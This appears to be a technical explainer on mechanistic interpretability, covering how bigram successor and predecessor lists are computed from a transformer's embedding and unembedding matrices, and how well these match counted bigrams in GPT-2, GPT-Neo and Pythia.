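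Subtracting the average row of W_U from every row also leaves predictions unchanged, and it makes the average score in each column zero. TransformerLens offers this option because it removes contributions that only raise every logit by the same amount. The subtraction also removes the constant c(a). In the New York example, the added 5 would raise the column's average by 5, so subtracting the average would remove it.

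Centring and the log-softmax give different scores, however. Suppose "York" has a probability of 0.5 after two different tokens, and the average log probability of all successors is −12 after one and −20 after the other. The centred scores of "York" would be 11.3 and 19.3. This difference can come entirely from unseen successors, whose exact scores hardly affect the model's predictions. The log-softmax gives −0.69 in both columns.

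The third average is the mean embedding over all tokens in the vocabulary. Subtracting it from every normalised embedding lowers each score in row b by b's average score. This keeps the raw predecessor list for b in the same order but can rearrange every successor list, because a token such as "the" loses more than a token that scores well in only a few columns. The new list ranks successors by how far their score for a exceeds their average score, which is closer to a ranking by mutual information. The subtraction also changes the predictions, so any probabilities should come from the table before this step.

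The same script can give different results in different versions of TransformerLens. Older versions folded the normalisation and did the first two kinds of centring when they loaded a model. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced a new loader that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for this processing. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the processing for logit-lens work, where it warns that the original weights give wrong attributions. The original weights are fine in the procedures above, which apply the complete final normalisation themselves, but they cause errors in code that multiplies the two matrices and relies on the gain already being folded in.

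### Position embeddings

In models that add a position vector to the token's embedding, the direct path carries both. Leaving out the position vector shows what the token contributes alone, while including the vector for a particular position shows what the direct path contributes there. Without normalisation, the position vector adds the same amount to every score in a row, so it can change successor lists but not the order of the raw predecessor list. With normalisation, it can affect both kinds of list, because σ depends on the sum of the two vectors.

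In the Calvin University notebook on GPT-2, the effect of adding the position vector varies between tokens. For "Alice", the first token of the example sentence, it replaces seven of the ten highest-scoring tokens, bringing in fragments such as "ignty" and "wcsstore". For "her", the tenth token, it only slightly reorders the top ten.

In the one-layer model with 4,096 tokens, position also explains why the direct path scores "Mrs" highest at "IN" in ACETYLCHOLINE, even though "utions" has the highest score in the column of "IN". The path's total there includes a position vector. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* separates the influences of token and position by giving each of the model's 1,024 positions its own set of weights, in effect adding 1,024 columns to M.

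Elhage and colleagues avoid the choice by studying models that use position only to compute where each attention layer attends. Rotary position encoding, a popular alternative, also keeps position out of the residual stream. In both kinds of model, the direct path's only input is the token's embedding.

### Why the scale is uncertain in models with layers

The procedures above divide each embedding by its own standard deviation, σ_a. In a model with layers, the final normalisation instead divides by the standard deviation of the whole running vector, which is the embedding plus everything the layers have added. The direct path's real contribution therefore differs from the calculated one by a factor that varies with the context.

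The difference can be large. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the length of the running vector grows by about 4.5% per layer on average. At that rate, it grows about eightfold over 48 layers. If the rate held from the embedding onward, dividing by σ_a would make the direct path's score differences about eight times too large.

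This error doesn't change the order of a successor list if it shrinks or grows all the scores by the same factor. But the bias adds fixed terms that don't scale with the rest, so the order can change when they are included. Suppose the embedding gives "York" a score of 16 and "the" a score of 8, and the bias adds 0 and 2. "York" then leads by 16 to 10. If only the embedding's part is divided by eight, "the" leads by 3 to 2.

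The repaired predecessor list depends on the scale of the scores even without a bias. Suppose that after token A, b has one serious competing token, which scores 0.2 higher, and that after token B it has ten, each of which scores 0.5 lower. Softmax gives b a probability of 0.45 after A and 0.14 after B. If all the scores were eight times as large, the probabilities would be 0.17 and 0.85, and B would replace A at the top of the list. The log-softmax removes arbitrary constants, but it doesn't correct the scale.

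*further comments* suggests that one can mostly treat the scaling factor as a constant, because it applies to the entire residual stream at a given token. This works for comparing the scores of different successors in a single context. But a predecessor list compares different current tokens, which don't share a context or a scaling factor.

The uncertainty also affects measurements of a component's contribution made by running the model. One method, direct logit attribution, multiplies the component's output by W_U using the normalisation scale from the original run. Another removes the component and recalculates the normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found that the two methods gave different results for attention heads in GPT-2 Small but agreed once layer normalisation was removed from the model. The direct path in a model with normalisation has the same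 ambiguity, so its contribution has no single correct size.

Researchers can narrow the uncertainty about scale by running the model, recording the final σ at many positions where a is the current token, and dividing a's embedding by the average σ. Without running the model, they can make the list at several scales and give more weight to tokens that stay near the top. Even at the right scale, the log-softmax gives the log-probabilities that the direct path would produce alone, whereas the model applies softmax to the sum of the direct path and all the layers' contributions.

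### Computing the lists for a large vocabulary

The smallest GPT-2 model has 50,257 tokens and a width of 768. Its full bigram table would have 2.5 billion entries and take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Separate embedding and unembedding matrices of this size hold only about 77 million numbers together, and a tied model such as GPT-2 needs half that. Elhage and colleagues therefore recommend keeping such products in factored form whenever possible. TransformerLens provides the class *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix* for this purpose. According to its documentation, computing the full product takes a lot of computation and can use a lot of GPU memory.

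A single successor list or raw predecessor list doesn't need the full table. Each takes about 39 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do almost instantly. The repaired predecessor list is the expensive one, because log Z(a) depends on every entry in column a. The solution is to compute the table in blocks of complete columns and throw each block away after use:

```
for each block of 1,000 current tokens:
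    S = W_U @ X[:, block] + b_U      # 50,257 by 1,000
    logZ[block] = logsumexp(S)       # down each column
    save the k best successors of each token in the block
```

Each block takes up about 200 megabytes, and 51 blocks cover the vocabulary. The whole pass takes about two trillion multiplications but only has to run once. Only the 50,257 values of log Z need to be stored, which take up about 200 kilobytes. The repaired predecessor list for any b then requires one row of scores and one subtraction per token.

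Storing the scores in two bytes instead of four would halve the size of each block but make the scores less accurate. In the standard 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 64 and 128 are 0.0625 apart. Large column constants can push scores into this range without affecting the predictions, and tokens whose scores differ by less than that spacing may then be tied or in the wrong order. Subtracting the average row of W_U beforehand removes the constants and reduces the rounding error.

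## What the lists show in trained models

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. They say little about M itself. They illustrate the leftover bigrams in M with a hand-picked example, "Barack" followed by "Obama", but don't count how many of the large entries are like it.

The paper examines the tables of the attention heads far more closely. Each head has a V by V table, W_U W_OV W_E, where W_OV is the d by d matrix that the head applies to whatever it reads. The entry for tokens a and b is how much attending to a raises the logit of b. The paper prints selected entries and links to full lists of the largest ones for several models, so readers can check the selection. Most heads in the one-layer models mainly copy, meaning that attending to a token raises the logit of that token and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones. Other large entries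 come from the tokenizer. For example, the tokenizer separates a backslash from the text after it, so the models learn which LaTeX commands can follow a backslash. Columns of M should contain similar tokenizer effects, since a backslash or a word fragment restricts the next token more than most whole words do.

### Self-prediction in GPT-2

GPT-2 ties its embedding and unembedding matrices, so its raw table is symmetric and tends to give each token a high score after itself. Aryaman Arora reported in the comments on *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a post about a paper on GPT-2 small, that multiplying GPT-2's embeddings by their own transpose gives "a near-perfect autoencoder", meaning that the highest-scoring token is the input token. His claim covers the whole vocabulary, but he gave no percentage. It is consistent with nostalgebraist's finding that the logit lens returns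 roughly the input token when applied before the first layer.

The exceptions in GPT-2 small follow from the lengths of the embeddings. Token v ranks above token u in u's own list when v's length times the cosine between the two exceeds u's length. For example, if u has length 3, v has length 4 and the cosine is 0.9, then in u's list u scores 3 × 3 = 9 and v scores 3 × 4 × 0.9 = 10.8. This happens with some words that begin with a space, because the same word without the space has a longer embedding that points in nearly the same direction.

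Other exceptions involve unprintable bytes and strings from the source code of web pages. In several of these pairs, the longer vector is the embedding of "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", which is one of the 20 longest in the vocabulary. The string occurs in product data on a bridal shop's website. A possible explanation is that the text used to build the tokenizer contained many such pages and the training text contained few, so these tokens would have been rare in training.

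In GPT-2 small, common tokens have shorter embeddings than rare ones on average, so length gives rare tokens an advantage in the model's lists. This pattern doesn't hold for all tied models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) plots embedding length against token frequency for a tied version of OLMo-1B, an openly documented model with about a billion parameters, after 10,000 training steps. Length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in a sample of English text and fell only for the most common tokens. It therefore helps to plot a tied model's embedding lengths before reading its lists.

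Below the token itself, a GPT-2 list should mostly contain tokens with similar embeddings. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, printed the nearest neighbours of tokens that they drew at random from GPT-2 medium. These are some of them:

| Token | Some of its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|
| Nissan | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota, Chevrolet |
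| 2018 | 2019, 2017, 2020, 2021 |
| police | Police, cops, Officers, RCMP |
| ussed | uss, ussions, USS, untled |

The neighbours of "Nissan" are words that could replace it in a sentence, whereas a bigram model would list words that come after it. A list ranked by dot product may have a different order from a nearest-neighbour list, because dot products also depend on vector length. Lopardo and colleagues' comparison of tied and untied matrices suggests why the table gives high scores to replacements. They fitted a rotation to align the matrices of an untied OLMo-1B as closely as possible with the matrix of the tied version. The average cosine between corresponding tokens was 0.67 for the untied output matrix and 0.42 for the untied input matrix. A tied model's raw table is therefore closer to a comparison of output vectors with one another, and two tokens have similar output vectors when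 they are likely in similar contexts.

### The shared offset in GPT-Neo

By contrast, the raw table of GPT-Neo 125M, an open model about the same size as GPT-2 small, returned the token with the longest embedding for every input token, according to Arora. Arora also found that the average cosine similarity between pairs of token embeddings was 0.960, compared with 0.225 in GPT-2 small. When all the vectors point in nearly the same direction, their lengths determine which dot product is largest.

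A reply in the same discussion traced this to a large vector that all the embeddings share. Their average length was 11.4, and the length of their mean was 11. Write each embedding as the mean m plus a remainder r. The score of b after a is then

m·m + m·r_a + m·r_b + r_a·r_b

The first two terms are the same for every b, so they can't affect a's successor list. The third term depends on b alone, so it adds the same amount to b's score in every list. Only the last term compares the two tokens. Given the reported lengths, the remainders are typically about 3 long, so a token scored against itself gets about 9 points from the last term. Because m has length 11, any unrelated token that extends 0.8 further than a in the direction of m gains about as much over a from the third term and can take first place. The tokens that extend furthest in that direction will therefore lead many of the lists.

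According to the reply, the average cosine fell from 0.93 to 0.0024 once the mean was subtracted. That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the dot products of vectors that sum to zero always average almost exactly zero. The comparison of 11 with 11.4 is better evidence. After subtraction, the average absolute cosine was still 0.18, about six times what random directions in 768 dimensions would give, so the vectors still share a good deal of structure. The formula implies that subtracting the mean removes the third term and should restore much of the self-prediction seen in GPT-2, but nobody in the discussion reported a recomputed successor list that would confirm this.

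Neel Nanda (2023), in *Mech Interp Puzzle 1*, turned the finding into an exercise, with code that repeats the check on 5,000 random tokens. A typical GPT-Neo embedding has a cosine of about 0.95 with the mean embedding. Nanda suspects that the offset acts as a bias that helps control the scale of layer normalisation, but he has no full explanation for it. He concludes that dot products and cosines depend on the zero point, which has no special meaning for an embedding.

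Of the 45 models in *Representational Capacity*, 14 have embeddings that are far from orthogonal to one another, typically with an average cosine between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all of the 14 have tied embedding and unembedding matrices, and they include small models such as Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. An average cosine well above zero means that the embeddings share a direction, which may distort these models' lists as it does GPT-Neo's, but one would have to compute the lists to see how badly.

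### Untied models

In untied models, self-prediction largely disappears. Lopardo and colleagues found an average cosine between a token's input and output vectors of 0.012 in an untied OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. *Representational Capacity* plots the values for individual tokens in several untied models, and most are also near zero, which suggests that the low averages don't come from large positive and negative values canceling out.

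These measurements concern the diagonal of M, which contains each token's score for following itself. The scores for pairs of different tokens are off the diagonal. Suppose the embedding of "New" is (1, 0), its unembedding is (0, 1), and the unembedding of "York" is (1, 0). The two vectors for "New" are orthogonal, but "York" still gets the highest score after "New". A diagonal near zero is roughly what one would expect from a good bigram table, since few words follow themselves. But if the embeddings and unembeddings used entirely separate dimensions, the diagonal would also be zero, along with the rest of M, and the table would contain no bigrams.

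Elhage and colleagues have some evidence against that second possibility. They put normalised embeddings and unembeddings into one matrix and looked for the directions along which the vectors vary most. Some directions captured variation in only one set, but others captured variation in both, so M could carry information.

Small cosines can also produce large scores, so two vectors that look almost orthogonal on a plot can encode a strong bigram. In a model of width 2,048, layer normalisation without a gain gives every embedding a length of about 45. With an unembedding of length 1, a cosine of 0.05 adds 2.3 to the logit, which multiplies the token's odds by about ten.

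Lopardo and colleagues fitted a rotation from input to output vectors and found average cosines of 0.44 in OLMo and 0.46 in Pythia after applying it. The two matrices therefore arrange the vocabulary in partly similar ways. The direct path does not apply this rotation, so the similarity doesn't make tokens predict themselves in M.

Lists from one untied model may not carry over to other models in the same family. Lee and colleagues calculated the cosines between 20,000 tokens in each of several Llama 3 models and correlated the results across models. The correlations were high for the unembeddings and low for the input embeddings of the untied models. M combines both matrices, so the similarities among its columns depend partly on the input embeddings. A convincing list from the 8-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence about the 70-billion-parameter one.

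### A direction for token frequency

Even without an offset in the embeddings, the output matrix can push the same tokens into many lists. *The Direction of Ignorance* describes a direction in the unembedding space that encodes how common each token is. To find it, the researchers counted tokens in the Pile, a large collection of text, and kept the most frequent 70% of each model's vocabulary. They then used least squares to find a vector p such that

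W_U p ≈ log P(b) + constant

for every token b. The fit requires the output matrix and the counts, and no run of the model. They tested how well the softmax of W_U p reproduced the token frequencies, using a measure of error that is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a uniform distribution. The error was low in all the trained models they examined from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families, which range from 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. In Pythia it started near 1 and fell about tenfold within a few hundred training steps. The evidence for the direction is thus systematic.

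If the normalised embedding of a contains λ times p, the direct path adds about λ log P(b) to the score of every successor b. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of a text and "Obama" 0.001%. Their log frequencies differ by 8.5, so a λ of 0.5 gives "the" an advantage of about 4.3 over "Obama". If the rest of the embedding gives "Obama" an advantage of 4, "the" still ranks higher. When many embeddings have a similar positive λ, their successor lists will begin with the same articles and punctuation marks. A negative λ would fill the lists with rare tokens.

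The researchers measured λ on the model's final vector, after all the layers, so its size for input embeddings is untested. There it is high at the start of a passage and declines as the context becomes more informative, and in Llama-3.1-70B it turns negative. In a tied model, the embedding of a is also row a of W_U, so (leaving normalisation aside) its dot product with p is roughly a's log frequency plus a constant. λ must then be larger for common tokens than for rare ones, which should tilt the lists of common tokens further toward other common tokens.

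A list full of common tokens can be correct, since the best bigram scores include overall frequency, but the reader learns very little about a from it. Subtracting each token's average score, as described above, removes the part of the frequency effect that all lists share. Removing p from the embeddings also removes the part that varies with λ.

### Summaries of the whole table

The complete table has billions of entries, too many for anyone to read. Elhage and colleagues looked for statistics that would summarize the tables of attention heads and measure copying. The same statistics apply to M, where copying amounts to a token predicting itself.

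The simplest summary is the diagonal, since M[a,a] is the score of a after itself. One can sum the diagonal to get the trace, or count how often a token ranks first, or among the first k, in its own column. For M, the count is safer because the trace depends on the arbitrary constants in the columns.

The other summary uses eigenvalues. A vector v, which assigns a weight to each token, is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ if Mv = λv. This λ is not the frequency loading above. If λ is positive, the tokens weighted by v raise the scores of that same group. The weights often have both signs. For example, singular words may raise one another's scores and lower those of plural words, while plural words do the reverse. A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues found mostly positive ones in 10 of the 12 heads of a one-layer model and concluded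 that these heads copy, which agreed with what they saw in the individual entries. Finding the eigenvalues of M takes little compute, because the nonzero ones are the same as those of W_E W_U, which is only d by d.

Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues don't prove copying, because eigenvectors need not be orthogonal. Consider a table for two tokens, with the current token in the columns as before:

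| Next token ↓ / Current token → | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −2 |
| B | 3 | 4 |

The table's eigenvalues, 1 and 2, are both positive, but A lowers its own score and predicts B. The eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (2, −3), point in nearly the same direction, so the table's effect on A depends on a small difference between large multiples of them. Positive eigenvalues still indicate copying on average, because their sum is the trace.

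In a tied model, the raw table W_Eᵀ W_E has no negative eigenvalues whatever W_E contains, so even an untrained model would pass the test. In untied models, the statistic gives information about self-prediction but can miss bigrams completely. For example, if ten tokens are arranged in a circle and each raises only the next one's score, M contains all ten bigrams, but its diagonal and trace are zero.

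### Chosen lists and odd entries

GPT-2 has 50,257 successor lists, so even if only one in a thousand looked meaningful, a writer could still find about 50 to print. A few good lists are therefore weak evidence about the typical one, unless the writer explains how they chose the tokens. Lee and colleagues' random draw is more informative. Alongside the car makers and the years, it also produced "ussed", whose neighbours include "Magikarp" and "mathemat".

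Odd entries are just as hard to judge. Among the attention-head entries, Elhage and colleagues found one in which "Israel" earlier in the text raises the score of "nes" after "K". This looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know that Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing such combinations into a search engine and checking the suggested completions. This can explain an entry that seemed meaningless, but a failed search doesn't show that the entry is noise, since the training text may contain strings that hardly anyone searches for.

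Some entries are probably noise. Lee and colleagues note that a tokenizer can contain tokens that never occur in the training text, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", whose embeddings are likely still at their random initial values. Sorting such a token's scores still produces a ranked list of successors that looks like any other.

An odd entry can also be a by-product of something the model learned. Elhage and colleagues note that a head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay", because it stores the three-token pattern as two separate tables of pairs. The limited width of M forces similar compromises, and the high score of "utions" after "IN" in the one-layer model may be one of them. Distinguishing such a by-product from a real but unfamiliar bigram requires counting how often the pair occurs in the text.

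## How well the product matches counted bigrams, and which layers supply the rest

Chang and Bergen compared the predictions of small models with bigram counts from web text. When they switched off the layers of three models, leaving little more than the embedding and unembedding matrices, the correlations between predictions and counts ranged from 0.31 to 0.68. When they switched a well-chosen part of the layers back on, the correlations rose to between 0.96 and 0.99. The two matrices clearly depend on the layers to predict bigrams. It is harder to tell how much bigram information M contains by itself, because predictions based only on how common each token is might also reach a correlation of 0.6 or more.

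### Comparing surprisals

For each token in a sample of English web text, Chang and Bergen compute one surprisal under the model and another under a bigram model made from counts. If the model gives "York" a probability of 0.4 after "New" and the counts give 0.5, the two surprisals are 0.92 and 0.69. The score is the Pearson correlation r between the two lists of surprisals. It is 1 if the paired surprisals lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. Chang and Bergen prefer r to cross-entropy because it is easier to compare across models and takes less computation when the bigram surprisals are already stored. They report that both measures give similar patterns.

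For complete models, r is between 0.58 and 0.74. It falls short of 1 largely because the models use earlier tokens as well as the current one. In the Pythia family, r falls from 0.737 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.632 for the one-billion-parameter model.

### Searching for a bigram subnetwork

To find out which weights are enough for bigram predictions, Chang and Bergen freeze a trained model and learn a mask, which multiplies each weight in the layers by a number between 0 and 1. Each mask entry k depends on a learned number m:

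k = 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T))

Every m starts at 0, so every entry starts at 0.5. Each training step divides the temperature T by 1.001, which pushes the entries towards 0 or 1. If T starts at 1, for example, an m of 0.05 gives an entry of 0.51 at first and above 0.999 after 5,000 steps. The search stops when the number of entries between 0.1 and 0.9 falls below 1% of the number above 0.9, which usually takes 5,000 to 10,000 steps. The mask then either keeps or removes each weight, and the weights it keeps form the bigram subnetwork.

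Writing K for the mask, training minimises

cross-entropy(bigram probabilities, masked model's probabilities) + λ ‖K‖₁ / |K|

The first term is low when the masked model matches the counts. In the second term, ‖K‖₁ is the sum of the mask's entries and |K| is the number of entries, so the penalty is λ times the average entry. A larger λ leaves fewer weights. With λ at zero, about half of the weights stay, because there is no penalty to remove those that make no difference.

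The mask does not cover the embedding matrix, the unembedding matrix or the normalisation parameters. A mask of all zeros therefore leaves little more than the direct path, so running the model with this mask tests M.

### The results

Chang and Bergen ran this test on two Pythia models, which are untied, and on a replication of GPT-2 small that Chang, Tu and Bergen trained from scratch for *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023). The table gives r for each model, with λ set to zero in the subnetwork rows.

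| What remains of the model | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and unembeddings alone | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |
| The same with a fitted linear map between them | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |
| Best subnetwork | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Best subnetwork, random layers but trained embeddings and unembeddings | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
| Best subnetwork, everything random | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
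| Full model | 0.690 | 0.632 | 0.680 |

Chang and Bergen conclude that the embeddings alone do not recreate the bigram table that Elhage and colleagues describe for a model with no layers. They don't find this surprising, and it fits the argument that M holds only what the layers don't supply. For two of the models, the bare matrices score almost the same as the full model, probably by coincidence. The full model differs from the bigrams because it uses more context, while the bare matrices differ because they lack what the layers add.

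### Would token frequency do as well?

A model that ignores the current token and assigns each next token a probability equal to its overall frequency contains no bigram information. Its surprisals would still correlate with those of a bigram model, because log P(b|a) equals log P(b) plus the pointwise mutual information of a and b, and log P(b) is what the frequency model predicts.

Chang and Bergen report no such baseline. The nearest figure comes from Chang and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.632 between a token's log frequency and its log probability under a 5-gram model, which predicts from the previous four tokens. They took the counts from the replication's training text and compared the two on a million tokens of unseen text. Bigram probabilities use less context than 5-gram probabilities, so they probably correlate more strongly with overall frequency, which would put the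 bigram baseline above 0.63. If so, the bare matrices of Pythia 1B and of the replication do about as well as frequency alone, and those of Pythia 160M do much worse.

The replication gives another reason to suspect that r mostly reflects how common the tokens are. It has the highest r of the three, even though its M is symmetric and so gives a pair of tokens the same score in either order. M is symmetric because the replication must use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which we can infer from its size. Its layers have 84.9 million weights, and one matrix for a vocabulary of 50,004 tokens at a width of 768 adds 38.4 million. The total of 123.3 million is close to the 124 million parameters that Chang and colleagues state, whereas a second vocabulary matrix would bring it to about 162 million.

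The first row may also include more than M. The mask for Pythia 160M has 84,934,656 entries, exactly the number of weights in the model's attention and MLP matrices, so it doesn't cover the bias vectors, which each layer adds regardless of its input. If Chang and Bergen left the biases in place, the "empty" model adds the same vector to every embedding, and that vector could supply token frequencies even if M contained none.

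The same problem occurs in other work on surprisal. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) found that Pythia 70M's surprisals had a rank correlation of up to 0.95 with token frequency early in training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, warn that all the simple predictors they compare with models' probabilities correlate with one another. One of these, the similarity of a word to its context, correlated with log frequency at up to 0.69, so its apparent link to the models' predictions could come from frequency. Frequency and bigrams can also be hard to separate in human data. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found that frequency and bigram surprisal correlated about equally well with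 most measures of reading time.

A partial correlation would separate the two. It measures how strongly two lists agree after one removes what each shares linearly with a third. If r_mb is the correlation between the bare matrices' surprisals and the bigram surprisals, and r_mf and r_bf are the correlations of each with frequency, then

partial r = (r_mb − r_mf r_bf) / √((1 − r_mf²)(1 − r_bf²))

The replication's published r_mb of 0.68 is compatible both with M adding almost nothing to frequency and with M containing a fair amount of bigram information. If r_bf is 0.70, for example, the partial correlation is only 0.07 when r_mf is 0.95, but 0.37 when r_mf is 0.70.

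Chang and colleagues made a correction of this kind for their complete models. They removed the part of the 5-gram log probabilities that log frequency could predict, then used the remainder to predict the models' final surprisals. Frequency explained 27% of the variance and the remainder another 33%, so those models had learned more than frequency. The same calculation could be done for the bare matrices without any new training.

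### What the correlation misses about a list

Even a corrected r would not measure the quality of a successor list, because it uses only the probability of the token that came next in the text and so may not reflect a wrong token at the top. Suppose a table holds perfect bigram probabilities, and someone changes every column to give one meaningless token 90% of the probability. All the other probabilities fall to a tenth of their former value, and every surprisal rises by 2.3. The correlation is still 1, although every successor list now begins with the same wrong token. Self-prediction in tied models can go undetected in a similar way, since few words follow themselves in text.

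The measure can also understate the match. Suppose the meaningless token takes 99.9% of the probability in half of the columns and none in the rest. Surprisals after the affected tokens rise by 6.9, and the others don't change. If the bigram surprisals have a standard deviation of 3 and the affected tokens make up a random half of the text, r falls to about 0.66, even though the real successors are still in perfect order in every column.

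Pythia 160M's low r of 0.305 therefore doesn't prove that its successor lists are worthless. A more direct test would count how many of each token's ten most frequent successors in a text also have one of the ten highest scores in that token's column. Chang and Bergen do not report this overlap, and it would also favour common tokens unless it were compared with a list of the ten most frequent tokens overall.

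### Why a fitted map finds more

Placing a d by d matrix L between the two matrices changes the table of scores from W_U W_E to W_U L W_E. Chang and Bergen fitted L to map the input embeddings to the final vectors of the bigram subnetwork, whose predictions were already close to the counted probabilities. They used ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients. Adding L raised r from 0.628 to 0.936 in Pythia 1B and from 0.680 to 0.921 in the replication.

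W_U L W_E, like M, has rank at most d, so this limit can't be the main reason M scores so low in these two models. The embeddings contain enough information to predict bigrams fairly well, but they must be transformed to line up with the unembeddings. In Pythia 160M, the fitted map reaches only 0.615. That model may need a nonlinear step, or the regression may have found a poor map.

A successful fit doesn't mean that the model uses the map. In Pythia 1B, L has 4.2 million free entries, all fitted to reproduce bigram predictions. If the model's width equaled its vocabulary size, a linear map could send each token's embedding to any target, so even random embeddings would give a perfect bigram table. Real models are far narrower, so the map has less of this freedom, but it still has some.

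Chang and Bergen argue from this that the tuned lens, which fits a linear map to read a prediction out of an intermediate layer, may produce false positives, meaning predictions that the map constructs but the model never makes. The logit lens and the plain successor list have the opposite fault of missing information that only the next layer can use.

The mask search has a similar problem. In models with trained embeddings and unembeddings but random layers, it found subnetworks that scored nearly as high as those in fully trained models. In Pythia 160M, they scored just as high. So the existence of a good bigram subnetwork is weak evidence of what the layers have learned. Better evidence comes from how the first layer changes the vectors in the full model and from the effect of removing the subnetwork.

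### The first MLP layer

In every model, r stopped improving once the subnetwork had about 10 million weights, whether the model had 70 million parameters or a billion. Much smaller subnetworks reached nearly the same r. For their closer analyses, Chang and Bergen chose the sparsest subnetwork whose r was within 0.04 of that of the subnetwork they found without a penalty.

| Model | Weights in the subnetwork | Share of masked weights | r |
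|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 7.24 million | 8.5% | 0.953 |
| Pythia 1B | 1.38 million | 0.17% | 0.959 |
| GPT-2 small replication | 0.92 million | 1.1% | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.90 million | 1.1% | 0.952 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.73 million | 0.10% | 0.946 |

The first MLP layer contains more of the subnetwork's weights than any other layer. In the fully trained Pythia 1B, the MLP layers hold 82.1% of the subnetwork and the attention layers 17.9%. Most of the subnetwork's attention weights are in the matrices that determine what a head outputs rather than where it attends, as one would expect, since bigram predictions use only the current token.

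However, the search favours the first MLP even in a model with random weights, which has learned no bigrams. Chang and Bergen suggest that early layers may receive larger gradients, which would affect both model training and the mask search. The mask's location alone is therefore weak evidence that the first MLP stores bigrams.

The full models provide independent evidence that the first layer matters. Chang and Bergen used 128,000 tokens in context to fit a linear map from each layer's vectors to the final vectors and another back to the input embeddings. They measured how much each map rotates the vectors. A d by d map has d eigenvalues, usually complex numbers, and the angle of each gives the rotation along the corresponding directions. The median angle is 0 degrees for a map that only stretches and about 90 degrees for a random map.

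In GPT-2 large, the first layer reduced the median rotation needed to reach the final vectors from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees and increased the rotation back to the input embeddings from 0 to 56.2 degrees. In the bigram subnetwork of Pythia 160M, the corresponding changes were from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees and from 0 to 47.0 degrees. Random subnetworks of the same size changed much less. M applies W_U to the embeddings before any of this rotation, which helps explain why it misses so much.

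The subnetworks also last through training. Chang and Bergen repeated the search on 16 saved stages of two Pythia models and 21 of the replication. In Pythia 1B, the subnetworks matched bigrams best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the whole model came closest to bigram predictions. After that, the search needed more weights to get the same result. With 500,000 weights, the estimated r was 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at step 143,000, the end of training. They suggest this may be because the model partly reuses these weights for more complex predictions.

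Removing the bigram subnetwork from a full model severely damages it, as Chang and Bergen found by measuring the loss on 1.2 million tokens of unseen text. Removing a random set of weights of the same size and distribution over layers had almost no effect. Removing an "optimal" subnetwork, trained to imitate the full model with as few weights as possible, did similar damage, although it was slightly larger. In Pythia 1B, the optimal subnetwork contained 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork's weights, about 15 times as many as expected by chance.

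The model clearly depends on these weights, but removing them damages much more than bigram prediction. Without them, GPT-2 large produced only line breaks. A model that had lost only its bigram knowledge should still be able to use the rest of the context. The first layer's output feeds every later layer, so disturbing it may break many abilities at once. Chang and Bergen note that other weights might be able to make the same bigram predictions, so their subnetworks need not contain everything a model knows about bigrams.

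### Passing embeddings through the first MLP

One way to bring part of this missing step into the lists is to pass each embedding through the first MLP before unembedding it. Researchers who study GPT-2 call the result an effective embedding. In its simplest form, the successor list becomes:

```
effective_successors(a, k):
    x = W_E[:, a]
    h = x + mlp_1(norm_1(x))
    scores = W_U @ final_norm(h) + b_U
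    return top_k(scores, k)
```

Here norm_1 is the normalisation before the first MLP. The predecessor list also uses h in place of the raw embedding, with the log-softmax still taken down each column. For GPT-2 small, the extra step takes about 240 billion multiplications for the whole vocabulary, compared with about two trillion for the table of scores.

The method still needs no text, and it removes the symmetry that M has when embeddings are tied. But Chang and Bergen's high correlations can't be used to estimate how well it works, because their subnetworks keep selected weights from every layer, while this calculation uses the whole first MLP, including parts that may do something other than predict bigrams.

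The calculation's faithfulness depends on the order of the layers. In GPT-2, the first MLP reads the embedding after the first attention layer has added its output, so skipping attention gives the MLP an input it would not receive in a normal run. A common compromise is to include attention but let each head attend only to the current token. In Pythia, the first attention layer and first MLP work in parallel, and both read the original embedding. The MLP's output therefore depends only on the current token, and h is an exact part of the running vector in every context.

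The table is now W_U H, where the columns of H are the normalised effective embeddings. Its rank is still at most d, but H is now the output of a nonlinear function rather than a matrix of the model's weights, so one can't split the scores into separate effects of the input's parts. For example, if an MLP unit outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, a contribution of 3 from the token and −2 from its position give 1 together, but 3 and 0 separately. In GPT-2, one therefore has to choose a position before computing H, and can't remove its effect afterwards by subtraction.

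### Running the model on a single token

A simpler way to include the layers is to run the whole model on a text that consists of token a alone and sort its predictions. This uses the correct final normalisation and gives real probabilities. Attention also becomes simple, because every head gives the only position a weight of 1. Running GPT-2 small on every token in the vocabulary takes about six trillion multiplications, roughly three times as many as computing the plain table.

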